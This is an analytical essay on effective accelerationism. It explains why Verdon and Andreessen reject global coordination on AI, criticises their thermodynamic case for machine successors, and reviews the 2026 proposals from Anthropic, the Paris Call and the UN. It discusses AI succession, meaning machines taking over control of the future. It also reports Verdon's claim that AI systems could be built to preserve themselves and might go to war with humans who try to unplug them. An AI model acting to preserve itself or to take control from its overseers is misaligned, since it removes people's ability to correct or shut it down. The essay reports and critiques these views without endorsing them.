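# Why accelerationists reject global coordination over AI succession

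## The accelerationists, and what they are asked to coordinate on

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members hold that technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), should go as fast as possible, and they oppose international agreements to slow or steer it. Some also accept that machine minds may one day take over from humans. The best known of these is Guillaume Verdon, an engineer who helped found the movement under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos".

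AI succession means that control over the future passes from humans to AI systems. Humans might die out, or they might live on, perhaps very comfortably, without deciding anything that matters. Writers on the subject call the minds that would then be in charge posthuman, meaning that they come after humans and differ deeply from them. The word covers both remote descendants of people and machines that people build.

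Disputes about succession tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether succession would be good, which depends on what the new minds would be like, whether they would have experiences that matter morally, and what would happen to humans. The second is how fast to move towards it. The third is who should decide: the laboratories, national governments, all states jointly, or nobody, with competition settling the outcome.

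Views on whether machines should succeed humans are largely independent of views on how fast AI should be developed. Someone may hope that machines inherit the future and still want the next few decades to go slowly, because rushing could produce bad successors and leave no chance to try again. Someone else may want AI quickly, purely as a tool for people, and regard succession as a catastrophe or a fantasy. Global coordination means agreement among states, and the laboratories under them, to slow, limit or steer the development of advanced AI. It mainly concerns the speed of development and who has authority over it. An accelerationist who argues that machine successors would be good therefore still needs a separate argument for rejecting coordination.

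### The founders and their allies

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in a May 2022 tweet and later admitted that it was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

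On 10 July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous founder, published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they described as quickly assembled points from public and private conversations. They referred readers to an earlier "original post" by a third writer, Swarthy. They argued from thermodynamics that civilisation should grow and capture more energy, and they preferred competition among many firms and groups to control from above. They credited Nick Land, the British philosopher whose work in the 1990s started accelerationism, with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. Their talk of techno-capital, which treats technology and markets as one system that feeds its own growth, also shows Land's influence.

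*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", where a substrate is the physical material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon. It adds that "parts of e/acc", including Beff, consider themselves "post-humanists". Since it attributes post-humanism only to some members, a person could join the movement without wanting machines to succeed humans.

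Both founders have repeatedly said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, The New Atlantis reported, and bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable while hoping that "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry" would lose. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, and accuse them of letting fear guide technology. Their position is compatible with a good deal of technical caution, provided that no authority imposes it.

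In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Verdon ran the Beff Jezos account. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reported later that month that Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Extropic is developing a new kind of chip for running AI models and has received about $14 million in seed funding, according to *Guillaume Verdon*, an interview by the libertarian magazine Reason. The interviewers introduced Verdon's work as an effort to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) quickly and keep it beyond the control of any single corporation or government. The second aim matters as much as the first to the question of global coordination, because a global authority over AI can look to Verdon like the concentration of power that e/acc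 exists to prevent.

The movement's most prominent supporter is Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI companies. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his X profile, as did Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which has 5,200 words, 15 parts and 113 uses of the phrase "We believe", according to *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (Jones, 2023). The manifesto was meant to answer the prevailing pessimism about technology, a purpose he and Ben Horowitz discussed that month in a podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). Andreessen named Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They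 Got a Decel President Instead*, the manifesto formalised a position that had already caught on among technology executives and pseudonymous posters.

Verdon and Andreessen both stand to earn more if AI grows quickly. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not make them false. The heads of AI laboratories who ask for rules also have commercial interests.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI market-research firm Emerj and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, is willing, like Verdon, to see posthuman minds inherit the future. He differs from e/acc in arguing that humans should govern the creation of any such "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it decide what happens next.

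### What governments and laboratories have proposed

In e/acc's first years, the proposal most prominent to its members was a pause in AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "institute a moratorium". They also called for new systems of auditing, certification and monitoring. Over a thousand people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Two months later, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a separate statement from the Center for AI Safety on the "risk of extinction from AI". No pause followed, and the laboratories have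 long since built models more powerful than GPT-4.

In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic asked for something milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow, but not halt, improvements to their models so that work on the risks has time to keep up. He expected that progress would "still seem fast". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Amodei had anticipated part of this criticism, noting that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn accusations of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they should restrain. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out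 principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

Agreement between states has focused more on measurement than on speed. At a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, Altman for common standards on measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Amodei for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also reports Altman saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Such a rule could stop a project outright, but Altman offered it as a principle for companies. The international cooperation he then requested covered standards, incident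 reports and secure channels for sharing information about threats.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable of their time, and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

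The signatories set no shared risk limits, meaning a level of danger or capability at which all of them would stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Each developer can therefore keep its promises while setting its own threshold or racing.

Counts of the signatories vary. The Dutch government lists nine states, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the Call's principles. As of 10 November, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussions. These absences matter more than the total, because an agreement without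 the two leading AI powers could not hold back frontier AI development even if it contained a limit.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a wider request on 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's news service, in a report carried by allAfrica (2026), said he wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice.

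Guterres said that the purpose was not to stop innovation, but that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, the second remark would require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind, but nothing in the list would make them do so. At the Security Council the next day, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and methods to verify risks. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that the public trusts because governments hold them to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) summarised that speech, which gave a large role to two existing UN bodies: a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the one-year deadline will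 fall to the next Secretary-General.

### A pause, a standing body and an agreed handoff

"Global coordination" can refer to quite different agreements, and an objection to one of them may not touch the others.

A pause stops a particular activity for a time. To negotiate one, states need a threshold (GPT-4 in the 2023 letter), a way to check that nobody is training past it, and a condition for lifting the pause. A slowdown of Amodei's kind needs an agreed rate of progress instead, which is probably harder to measure. Neither settles the question of succession. After a six-month pause, for example, the laboratories may resume the same work with the same goal.

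A standing international body would set standards, revise them as models change, and examine systems or incidents, with no end date. Its powers could range from publishing advice to refusing permission for a training run. Guterres's request for independent oversight is consistent with such a body but doesn't specify how strong it should be. The Paris signatories were more cautious, and on sharing incident reports they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Much of the accelerationist case against coordination targets a powerful version of this body, one that could decide who may build what. In the proposals of autumn 2026, no government or company called for that version.

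In an agreed handoff, states would settle the conditions under which humans would let AI systems take over permanently, and how to judge whether a system met them. Of these agreements, only this one requires the parties to say what kind of successor would be good. Neither the Paris Call nor Guterres's framework is a plan for a handoff. The Paris signatories listed loss of control among the risks to manage, and a system has not succeeded its developers if they can still shut it down. At Bridgetown the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) described the purpose of Guterres's oversight in much the same terms.

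Accelerationists who want AI only as a tool for people can share the aim of keeping it under human control but object to global coordination as the means. The post-humanists in e/acc may reject the aim itself, since a treaty that kept AI under human control permanently would rule out the future they hope for, even if it regulated the industry lightly in the meantime.

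## The argument from thermodynamics, and how far it leads to machine successors

Verdon's willingness to see machines inherit the future rests on an argument from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. When a system uses it up and gives off waste heat, physicists say that the system has dissipated it. Entropy then rises, which means, roughly, that energy and matter have spread out over more of their possible arrangements. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord reasoned from these ideas to a programme:

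1. Matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself so as to extract more from its surroundings and preserve itself. Following the physicist Jeremy England, they call this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy.
3. Living things replicate because more copies use up free energy faster. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
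4. Intelligence is a faster form of this adaptation, since it lets an organism spot useful patterns within its lifetime. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and the market that allocates those resources is itself a form of intelligence.
6. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
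7. Most free energy lies beyond Earth, and to reach it intelligence will have to move to non-biological substrates.

Only the sixth step tells anyone what to do, and machines enter only in the seventh.

### What the equations limit

Verdon and bayeslord trace dissipative adaptation to a theorem they name after the physicists Jarzynski and Crooks. Crooks's relation, from 1999, compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. As a process releases more entropy into its surroundings, the reverse becomes exponentially less likely relative to the forward process.

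*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates Crooks's relation with a billiard table. Without friction, a film of the moving balls would look equally plausible forwards and backwards. With friction, the balls slow down and warm the cloth. For the shot to rewind, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat as a coordinated push, which is possible in principle, but nobody will ever see it happen. The relation gives the odds of the shot rewinding but doesn't predict which shot a player will take.

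England applied the same reasoning to things that copy themselves. The forward process turns one bacterium into two. In the reverse process, one of the two falls apart into exactly the food from which it grew. Since that is extraordinarily unlikely, copying must release at least a certain amount of entropy. In the version that England published in 2013, the result is

ln(g/δ) ≤ Q/kT + ΔS/k

Here g is the growth rate (for example, new copies per replicator per hour) and δ is the decay rate. Q is the heat released in making one copy, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. Boltzmann's constant, k, makes both terms on the right unitless.

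Suppose the right side is 5. The ratio g/δ can then be at most e⁵, so growth can be at most about 148 times as fast as decay. If one replicator in a thousand decays each hour, each replicator can make at most 0.148 copies an hour, or about one every seven hours. If the right side is 6, the maximum ratio is about 403.

The replicator need not reach the maximum. It may grow twice as fast as it decays, or it may grow more slowly than it decays and die out. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's relation, judged the physics behind it serious, and was similarly careful in saying that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster.

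England's own examples give little support to the idea that waste is a virtue. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), a preprint of the 2013 paper, England estimated the least heat that an *E. coli* bacterium could give off when it divides. He based the estimate on the probability that all the chemical bonds in a cell's proteins would break by themselves within a single 20-minute division, given that one such bond lasts about 600 years. Actual bacteria give off less than three times this minimum, and England found their efficiency remarkable.

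He also compared RNA with DNA. An RNA molecule that copies itself every hour and has a half-life of four years must dissipate at least about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction releases about 10. DNA has a half-life of some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy DNA at that speed. A durable replicator has to dissipate more energy to grow as fast as a fragile one. Persistence and growth can therefore compete for the same energy, which is a problem for anyone who treats them as a single goal.

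Even this modest reading of the formula may be too strong. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepted the thermodynamics but argued that the formula does not connect growth with decay as biologists observe it. England defined decay as a return to the original ingredients. Kolchinsky extended the formula to a population of n replicators and found that the dissipation per copy would have to be at least ln(g/δ) + ln n. This minimum rises without limit as n grows, and no real replicator can dissipate an infinite amount, so a replicator cannot both grow and revert to its ingredients at constant rates per head.

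Real organisms decay into something else. About 5 in 10,000 bacteria die and leave debris each generation. When Kolchinsky put that rate into the formula, the minimum entropy production came to 7.6, less than the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of its fuel, ATP. In the same units, England estimates that a dividing bacterium produces 330 billion. The minimum is so far below this figure that it is almost no help in understanding how bacteria grow.

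### Why dissipation does not predict life

The second step in the e/acc argument needs a comparison between futures, and England's later work on adaptation supplies one. It concerns a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives energy from an outside source, as a pond does from sunlight. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* lists four factors that determine which of two end states is more likely. The first is how close each state is to equilibrium, the condition in which nothing further would change. The second is how readily each would revert to the starting point, which reflects how complicated the route there is. The third and fourth are the average energy dissipated on the way and how much that amount varies from one path to another.

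More dissipation makes an outcome more likely if everything else is equal, but Verdon and bayeslord dropped that condition. This matters because the first two factors contain all the chemistry and biology of the system, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet. The LessWrong essayist pointed to Mercury, which has no life. Mercury is smaller than Earth but so close to the Sun that it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, since bare ground turns sunlight into heat just as a leaf does.

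One reader of the essay replied that this tests the theory at the wrong scale. Light passes through a patch of air above a field, so a structure that could catch it there might have an advantage, even if the ground would have absorbed the light anyway. The theory would need only some places where conditions favour order. That is a fair defence of dissipative adaptation as a hypothesis about how life began. It gives little support to e/acc, whose founders apply the principle to the whole universe. The universe has no known outside source of energy, so it does not meet the conditions of England's theory.

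England himself was cautious. In a 2015 paper, which another reader quoted under the essay, he wrote that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) adds that real living systems appear to tend towards intermediate rates. A version of the second step still holds, because life on Earth shows that structures that capture energy can arise and spread where energy flows and the chemistry is right. But this falls far short of showing a universal bias towards ever larger and cleverer civilisations.

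### From likely to good

Even a true forecast would not be enough to support the sixth step, because a conclusion about what people ought to do also needs a premise about what is worth wanting. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem. The LessWrong essayist observed that nature long had a "penchant for infant death", which people were right to resist. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the ecosystem.

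There is also no need to urge people to obey a law of nature, because they cannot break it. If thermodynamics made acceleration inevitable, a movement for it would be pointless, and if people can choose to slow down, thermodynamics has not settled the matter.

Verdon answered criticisms of this kind in 2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an episode of the podcast Manifold. Hsu asked what he would say to people who do not want humans to go away, however superior the replacement. Verdon said he understood the wish, since evolution selects for creatures that want their genes to survive, but that one should take an impartial view. From that view, he judges a form of life or a civilisation by its persistence, meaning how long it maintains itself and how much free energy it captures to do so. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale,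 which ranks civilisations by the energy they use.

When critics ask Verdon why he would risk so much suffering, he replies that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics. He regards pleasure and pain as rough signals of an organism's chances of survival, and argues that maximising pleasure for its own sake leads to slot machines, TikTok and drugs. He answers complaints that his framework is not human-centred enough by saying that people once made the same complaint about Galileo.

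Verdon has a point about pleasure. Many people would refuse a life of drugged contentment, and a moral theory that recommends one is probably wrong. But this is only a reason to doubt that pleasure is the sole good, and it doesn't show that energy capture is good instead. Physicists can measure energy objectively, as they can mass and temperature, but no measurement shows that more of any of them is better. Galileo corrected a belief about where the Earth is. Whether suffering matters is a different kind of question, and the lack of a physical unit for suffering doesn't answer it.

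Verdon also appeals to suffering in his own arguments. He told Hsu that people should avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, and that his opponents would bring about "a lot of suffering and, and oppression". Genetic engineering appealed to him as a way to prepare people for Mars because the alternative was to let vast numbers be born there, suffer and die. If he rejects suffering as a reason to slow AI down, he cannot consistently use it as a reason to oppose people who want to slow it down.

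Verdon's measure of progress also shifts during the interview between persistence, captured energy and total intelligence, which he calculates as a civilisation's power supply multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. He thinks these go together, because a system needs intelligence to anticipate threats and energy to run it, and he cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston in support. But a system can have one without another. Bacteria have outlasted most complex species without thinking, and a civilisation could capture enormous amounts of energy shortly before destroying itself.

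The 2026 version avoids one objection to the 2022 text, in which the universe was supposed to favour turning free energy into entropy. The objection is that black holes do this far better than life. The LessWrong essayist calculated that dropping a bacterial colony's food supply into a black hole left by a dead star would produce more entropy than the bacteria could by eating it, over any number of generations. Persistence is a better goal because it at least requires something to go on existing, but it is still a value that Verdon adds to the physics.

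He is also inconsistent about inevitability. He told Hsu that "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", but he also described a world government that would stifle it, and said that without e/acc's efforts to shift opinion "we would have pretty bad outcomes". These last two claims imply that people do have a choice and need reasons for making it.

### Whether unconscious minds would lose

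Many people who could accept a machine successor would still count it as a disaster if the machines that took over were brilliant but experienced nothing, because nothing would matter to anyone anymore. Verdon and bayeslord wanted to carry "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, but their phrase combines two things that might be separable, and intelligence might spread without consciousness.

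They dismissed the worry in one sentence, writing that there was no need to fear "zombie" forms of higher intelligence because these would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. Philosophers use "zombie" for a hypothetical being that behaves exactly as a conscious one does but has no inner experience. A zombie of that kind could not be at a disadvantage, because natural selection acts on what an organism does.

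The claim is more plausible about systems that would behave differently without consciousness. Perhaps evolution kept consciousness because it helps animals combine information or plan. But another design might do the same work without it, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Verdon and bayeslord asserted that consciousness appears in any intelligence of sufficient scale, but they gave no evidence for it. England's equations don't bear on the question, since a self-copying molecule of RNA satisfies them as well as a bacterium does. The LessWrong essayist therefore thought the best replicator might be a "mindless paperclipper", a machine that turns everything it can reach into some worthless product.

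By 2026 Verdon was treating machine consciousness as an open question. He told Hsu that it was about to become a serious debate, especially as AI systems begin to persist over time. That view is more defensible, but holding it means giving up the reassurance of 2022. Even a proof that conscious minds always win would not show that their lives were worth living, and whether they were is hard even to ask if suffering is not objective.

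### How far each of them goes

A person can tolerate or welcome succession without wanting human extinction. Those who tolerate it would let it happen because preventing it seems impossible or seems to require too much sacrifice, while those who welcome it think the future would be better with other minds in charge.

In 2022 Verdon welcomed machine successors. He and bayeslord disclaimed any allegiance to biology and recommended work on technologies that would hasten the move to other substrates. They argued that human intelligence would never have arisen if every species had feared its evolutionary offshoots. In a post that Reason quoted in December 2024, Beff Jezos went further, saying that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

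Verdon is milder in the 2026 interview, where he expects several kinds of being to share the future. He thinks some humans will remain biological but change quickly, perhaps with AI guiding changes to their genes, while others will merge with machines through wearable devices or implants. He also expects "pure synthetics", machines with no tie to humanity. He says he is "at peace with all these paths" and hopes for symbiosis, in which neither humans nor machines live as parasites on the other. He would upload his mind if he could, but feels no need to live forever.

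Verdon told Hsu that humans who stay as they are will "progressively become low fitness and die out". He presents this as a forecast, and nothing in the interview suggests that he wants it to happen. But he would not slow down to prevent it, and his slogan is "accelerate or die". Hsu was blunter, saying that something will have gone very badly wrong if some "ape-like thing" is still in charge in the far future. Hsu therefore welcomes succession outright, while Verdon mostly describes many different minds and leaves open which of them would be in charge. The only takeover Verdon plainly opposes is one by a single dominant AI, or by whoever controls it.

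Thermodynamics does not require even this much. There is free energy beyond Earth, and machines could probably reach it more easily than unmodified people. But Verdon also proposes engineering humans to live on Mars, and calls the biological substrate "totally underexplored", noting that very clever people run on about 20 watts while leading AI models need vastly more. His own examples allow for a spacefaring civilisation whose members are still biological. Verdon also offers no test for telling a good successor from a bad one, though Faggella considers such a test indispensable.

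Andreessen shares Verdon's hostility to slowdowns but has a different idea of what AI is. His June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" describes it as code and computers "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023). He wrote that AI has no goals and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune 2023). Verdon, who is less sure, told Hsu that today's systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves, but that developers could build ones that do, and that humans who threatened to unplug such machines might provoke a war with them.

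*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months after the essay, describes people as remaining in command. Jones quoted its line "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us" in the headline of her report. In a passage quoted in a second Fortune article (2023), Andreessen looks forward to "an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities to unimagined heights", where "our" refers to people.

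Silicon Florist's *a16z releases techno optimist manifesto* (2023) excerpts a passage that complicates this. In it, Andreessen admits that machines make decisions for people, but he thinks this is "more than offset" by the freedom that comes with material abundance. He sets no limit on how many decisions people might hand over, and if they handed over enough of the important ones, control would have passed to machines. But he values the arrangement for the freedom it gives humans, and in these passages he never looks forward to other minds replacing them. He rejects slowdowns without accepting succession, so his case against global coordination cannot depend on the thermodynamic god.

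## The case against an international slowdown

Verdon and Andreessen argue mostly against pauses and regulation, and neither sets out a case against an agreed handoff to AI. Their rejection of a coordinated succession is therefore partly an inference from their views on milder measures. The inference is fairly safe for Verdon, because an agreed handoff would let governments choose humanity's successor, and he said on Hsu's podcast that governments are the last people he wants in charge of AI. Andreessen expects people to remain in command, so the question of succession barely applies to his view.

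### Variance and the risk of losing everything

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord defend competition with a theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher. As they put it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which is how much its members differ in fitness. The population may consist of firms or ideas as well as organisms.

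Suppose that three groups of equal size multiply by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 each round, which makes the mean growth factor 1.1. After one round the fastest group has grown from a third of the population to 36.4%, and the slowest has shrunk to 30.3%. The new mean is

(1.0² + 1.1² + 1.2²) / (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) = 3.65 / 3.3 ≈ 1.106

The increase, about 0.006, equals the variance (0.0067) divided by the old mean. It occurs because the faster groups now make up more of the total, though no group has improved. After ten rounds the mean is about 1.153. It cannot pass 1.2 unless somebody tries something new. This is why Verdon and bayeslord want people to be free to experiment and think that over-regulation slows progress.

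The theorem does not cover whether the fastest-growing group benefits the others, or the risk of disasters that hit every group at once. If each round carries a 1% chance of losing everyone, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 10% growth per round, a population that survives 100 rounds ends up nearly 13,800 times its original size. The average over all outcomes, including extinction, is therefore still about 5,000 times the original size, despite a 63% chance that everyone dies. Verdon has particular reason to care about this risk, since he judges a civilisation by how long it persists.

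Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon, suggesting that critics of e/acc would take as much variance as they could get, provided that the risk of a terrible outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He said that breakthroughs come from rare, unpredictable events, and that a society that suppresses them becomes stiff and eventually cracks.

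Verdon is right that regulators cannot always tell a dangerous experiment from a promising one, so some good ideas would be lost. But people routinely give up some promising ideas to avoid dangerous ones. Verdon points to San Francisco's startup accelerators, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. Those investors can lose only the money they put in. If they had to stake everything they owned on every deal, they would almost certainly go broke, however good the odds.

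Verdon's better reply is that caution can also end in disaster. He imagines two Earths, one that accelerates and one under a repressive world government. An asteroid wipes out the second because it never developed the means to protect itself. This is a fair warning against permanent stagnation, but it has little bearing on a ten-year delay because impacts on that scale are very rare (the one that killed off the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago).

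In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) denies that there is a risk to weigh. He complains that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would recognise a danger zone. Asking for both is reasonable, but it is also a reason to want common evaluations of the kind the Paris signatories promised, which are a form of coordination.

### What a central authority can know

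The accelerationists also doubt that any authority could know enough to steer AI well. According to Verdon and bayeslord, officials rely on crude models of how society will respond to a new rule, and information loses accuracy as it passes up a hierarchy. Society is also chaotic, so a small initial error can grow into a large one. They argue that even a surveillance state that observed everything would fail, because it would have to reduce what it saw to models that humans can understand. Any corruption at the top would also affect everyone below.

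Andreessen (2023) reaches the same conclusion from economics in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He relies on Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices combine it better than a planner can. Andreessen writes that the people closest to the customer have the information, while the centre "knows nothing".

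This is a strong argument against planning an economy, but a slowdown requires much less knowledge. A town can set a speed limit without knowing where each driver is going, and an authority could limit the size of training runs without predicting how society will use the resulting models. Prices also leave out some of the information that matters here. The price of a model reflects its running costs and what customers will pay, but not the chance that it will help a stranger make a pathogen. Economists call a harm like this an externality, because it falls on people outside the transaction.

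Unpredictability is also a problem for accelerationists. If nobody can foresee the effects of a new regulation, nobody can foresee the effects of machines cleverer than any person, and optimism about those machines is also a forecast. Verdon would answer that markets don't depend on forecasts, because better companies replace badly run ones, whereas bad governments linger. That argument works well as long as society can survive the mistakes.

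By mid-2026 Verdon had softened his position, saying that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was important. Because little information reaches the top, he wanted the top to issue only a few simple instructions. His model was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. He allowed that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but said that no existing proposal had the right scope. He preferred no regulation until people understood how the technology works. He said this before Amodei and Guterres made their autumn proposals.

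The comparison with the Federal Reserve leaves room for some forms of coordination, because a single limit on the computing power used in training, or one agreed rate of progress, would resemble an interest rate quite closely. A standing body that examined the design of every model would do worse by Verdon's test. The knowledge argument, if sound, counts most heavily against an agreed handoff, since states would have to settle in detail what makes a mind fit to take over. Accelerationists discuss this kind of coordination least.

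### Baptists, bootleggers and open source

Andreessen's best-known argument against AI regulation is about who would benefit from it. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, he writes, two groups wanted the ban. Baptists thought drink was destroying the country's morals, and bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. In his account, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear a catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation shut out startups and developers of open-source software, which anyone can use and change. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on a podcast his firm sponsors.

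Andreessen thinks the "bootleggers", who profit from regulation, win even when the "Baptists", who sincerely believe it is needed, are right. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

In a section of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" headed "The Enemy", Marc Andreessen says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels, central planning, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also says that markets prevent monopolies, so he sees no need for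 a regulator to do it.

Verdon worries more about power than about profits. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a gap in capability so large that one company or country can dominate the others. He fears that safety rules will merge the leading laboratories with the state. Each country would then have a "singleton", an AI far more powerful than anything around it, and competition between singletons could lead to major wars. He also expects any central authority to attract people who want power for themselves, however decent its founders are. He considers Amodei a good person but thinks that others could take control of Anthropic from him.

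Verdon's remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible. He encourages people to contribute to open-source projects and to join laboratories other than the leading ones. He also wants a right to own computing hardware, modelled on the US Second Amendment right to bear arms. Everyone would own and control a personal AI. He said that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but the gap between individuals and the largest organisations should be smaller.

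Regulatory capture is a real danger, and a pause could help today's leaders by preventing rivals from catching up. But the Dodd-Frank example shows only that the banks grew after the law passed, and they might have grown as much or more without it. Verdon's description of the industry also suggests that power can concentrate without regulation. He praised the US government's AI policy for leaning towards deregulation, yet he also said that Anthropic seemed close to creating a singleton. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, which favours large laboratories with or without regulation.

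Making AI widely available lets more people use it to do harm. Verdon and Andreessen answer that defenders will have AI too, and Andreessen adds that hacking and making bioweapons are already crimes. Their reply is convincing for software, since a model that finds a flaw can often help fix it. It is less convincing for disease, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while defenders must protect whole populations. Developers also cannot recall a model after publishing it openly.

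One can oppose concentrated power without opposing all attempts to steer AI. Andreessen Horowitz published *Who Controls AI Acceleration* (2026), a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin argued for d/acc, which, according to a16z crypto's summary, means accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

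Andreessen questions the motives of his opponents, so his own are relevant too. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. In margin notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs replied that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen gets paid, and that he never examines this interest. Andreessen ends the essay by promising that his firm will back as many AI engineers as it can. Verdon, whose company is developing AI chips, was more candid. When he predicted that the next boom would come from physics-based computing, he told his interviewers that he was "biased".

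Andreessen Horowitz has made its interest in startups a political cause. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and said the issue was as important as any other in politics. The firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Another funder is Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which is one of the large laboratories the firm accuses of seeking rules to shut out startups.

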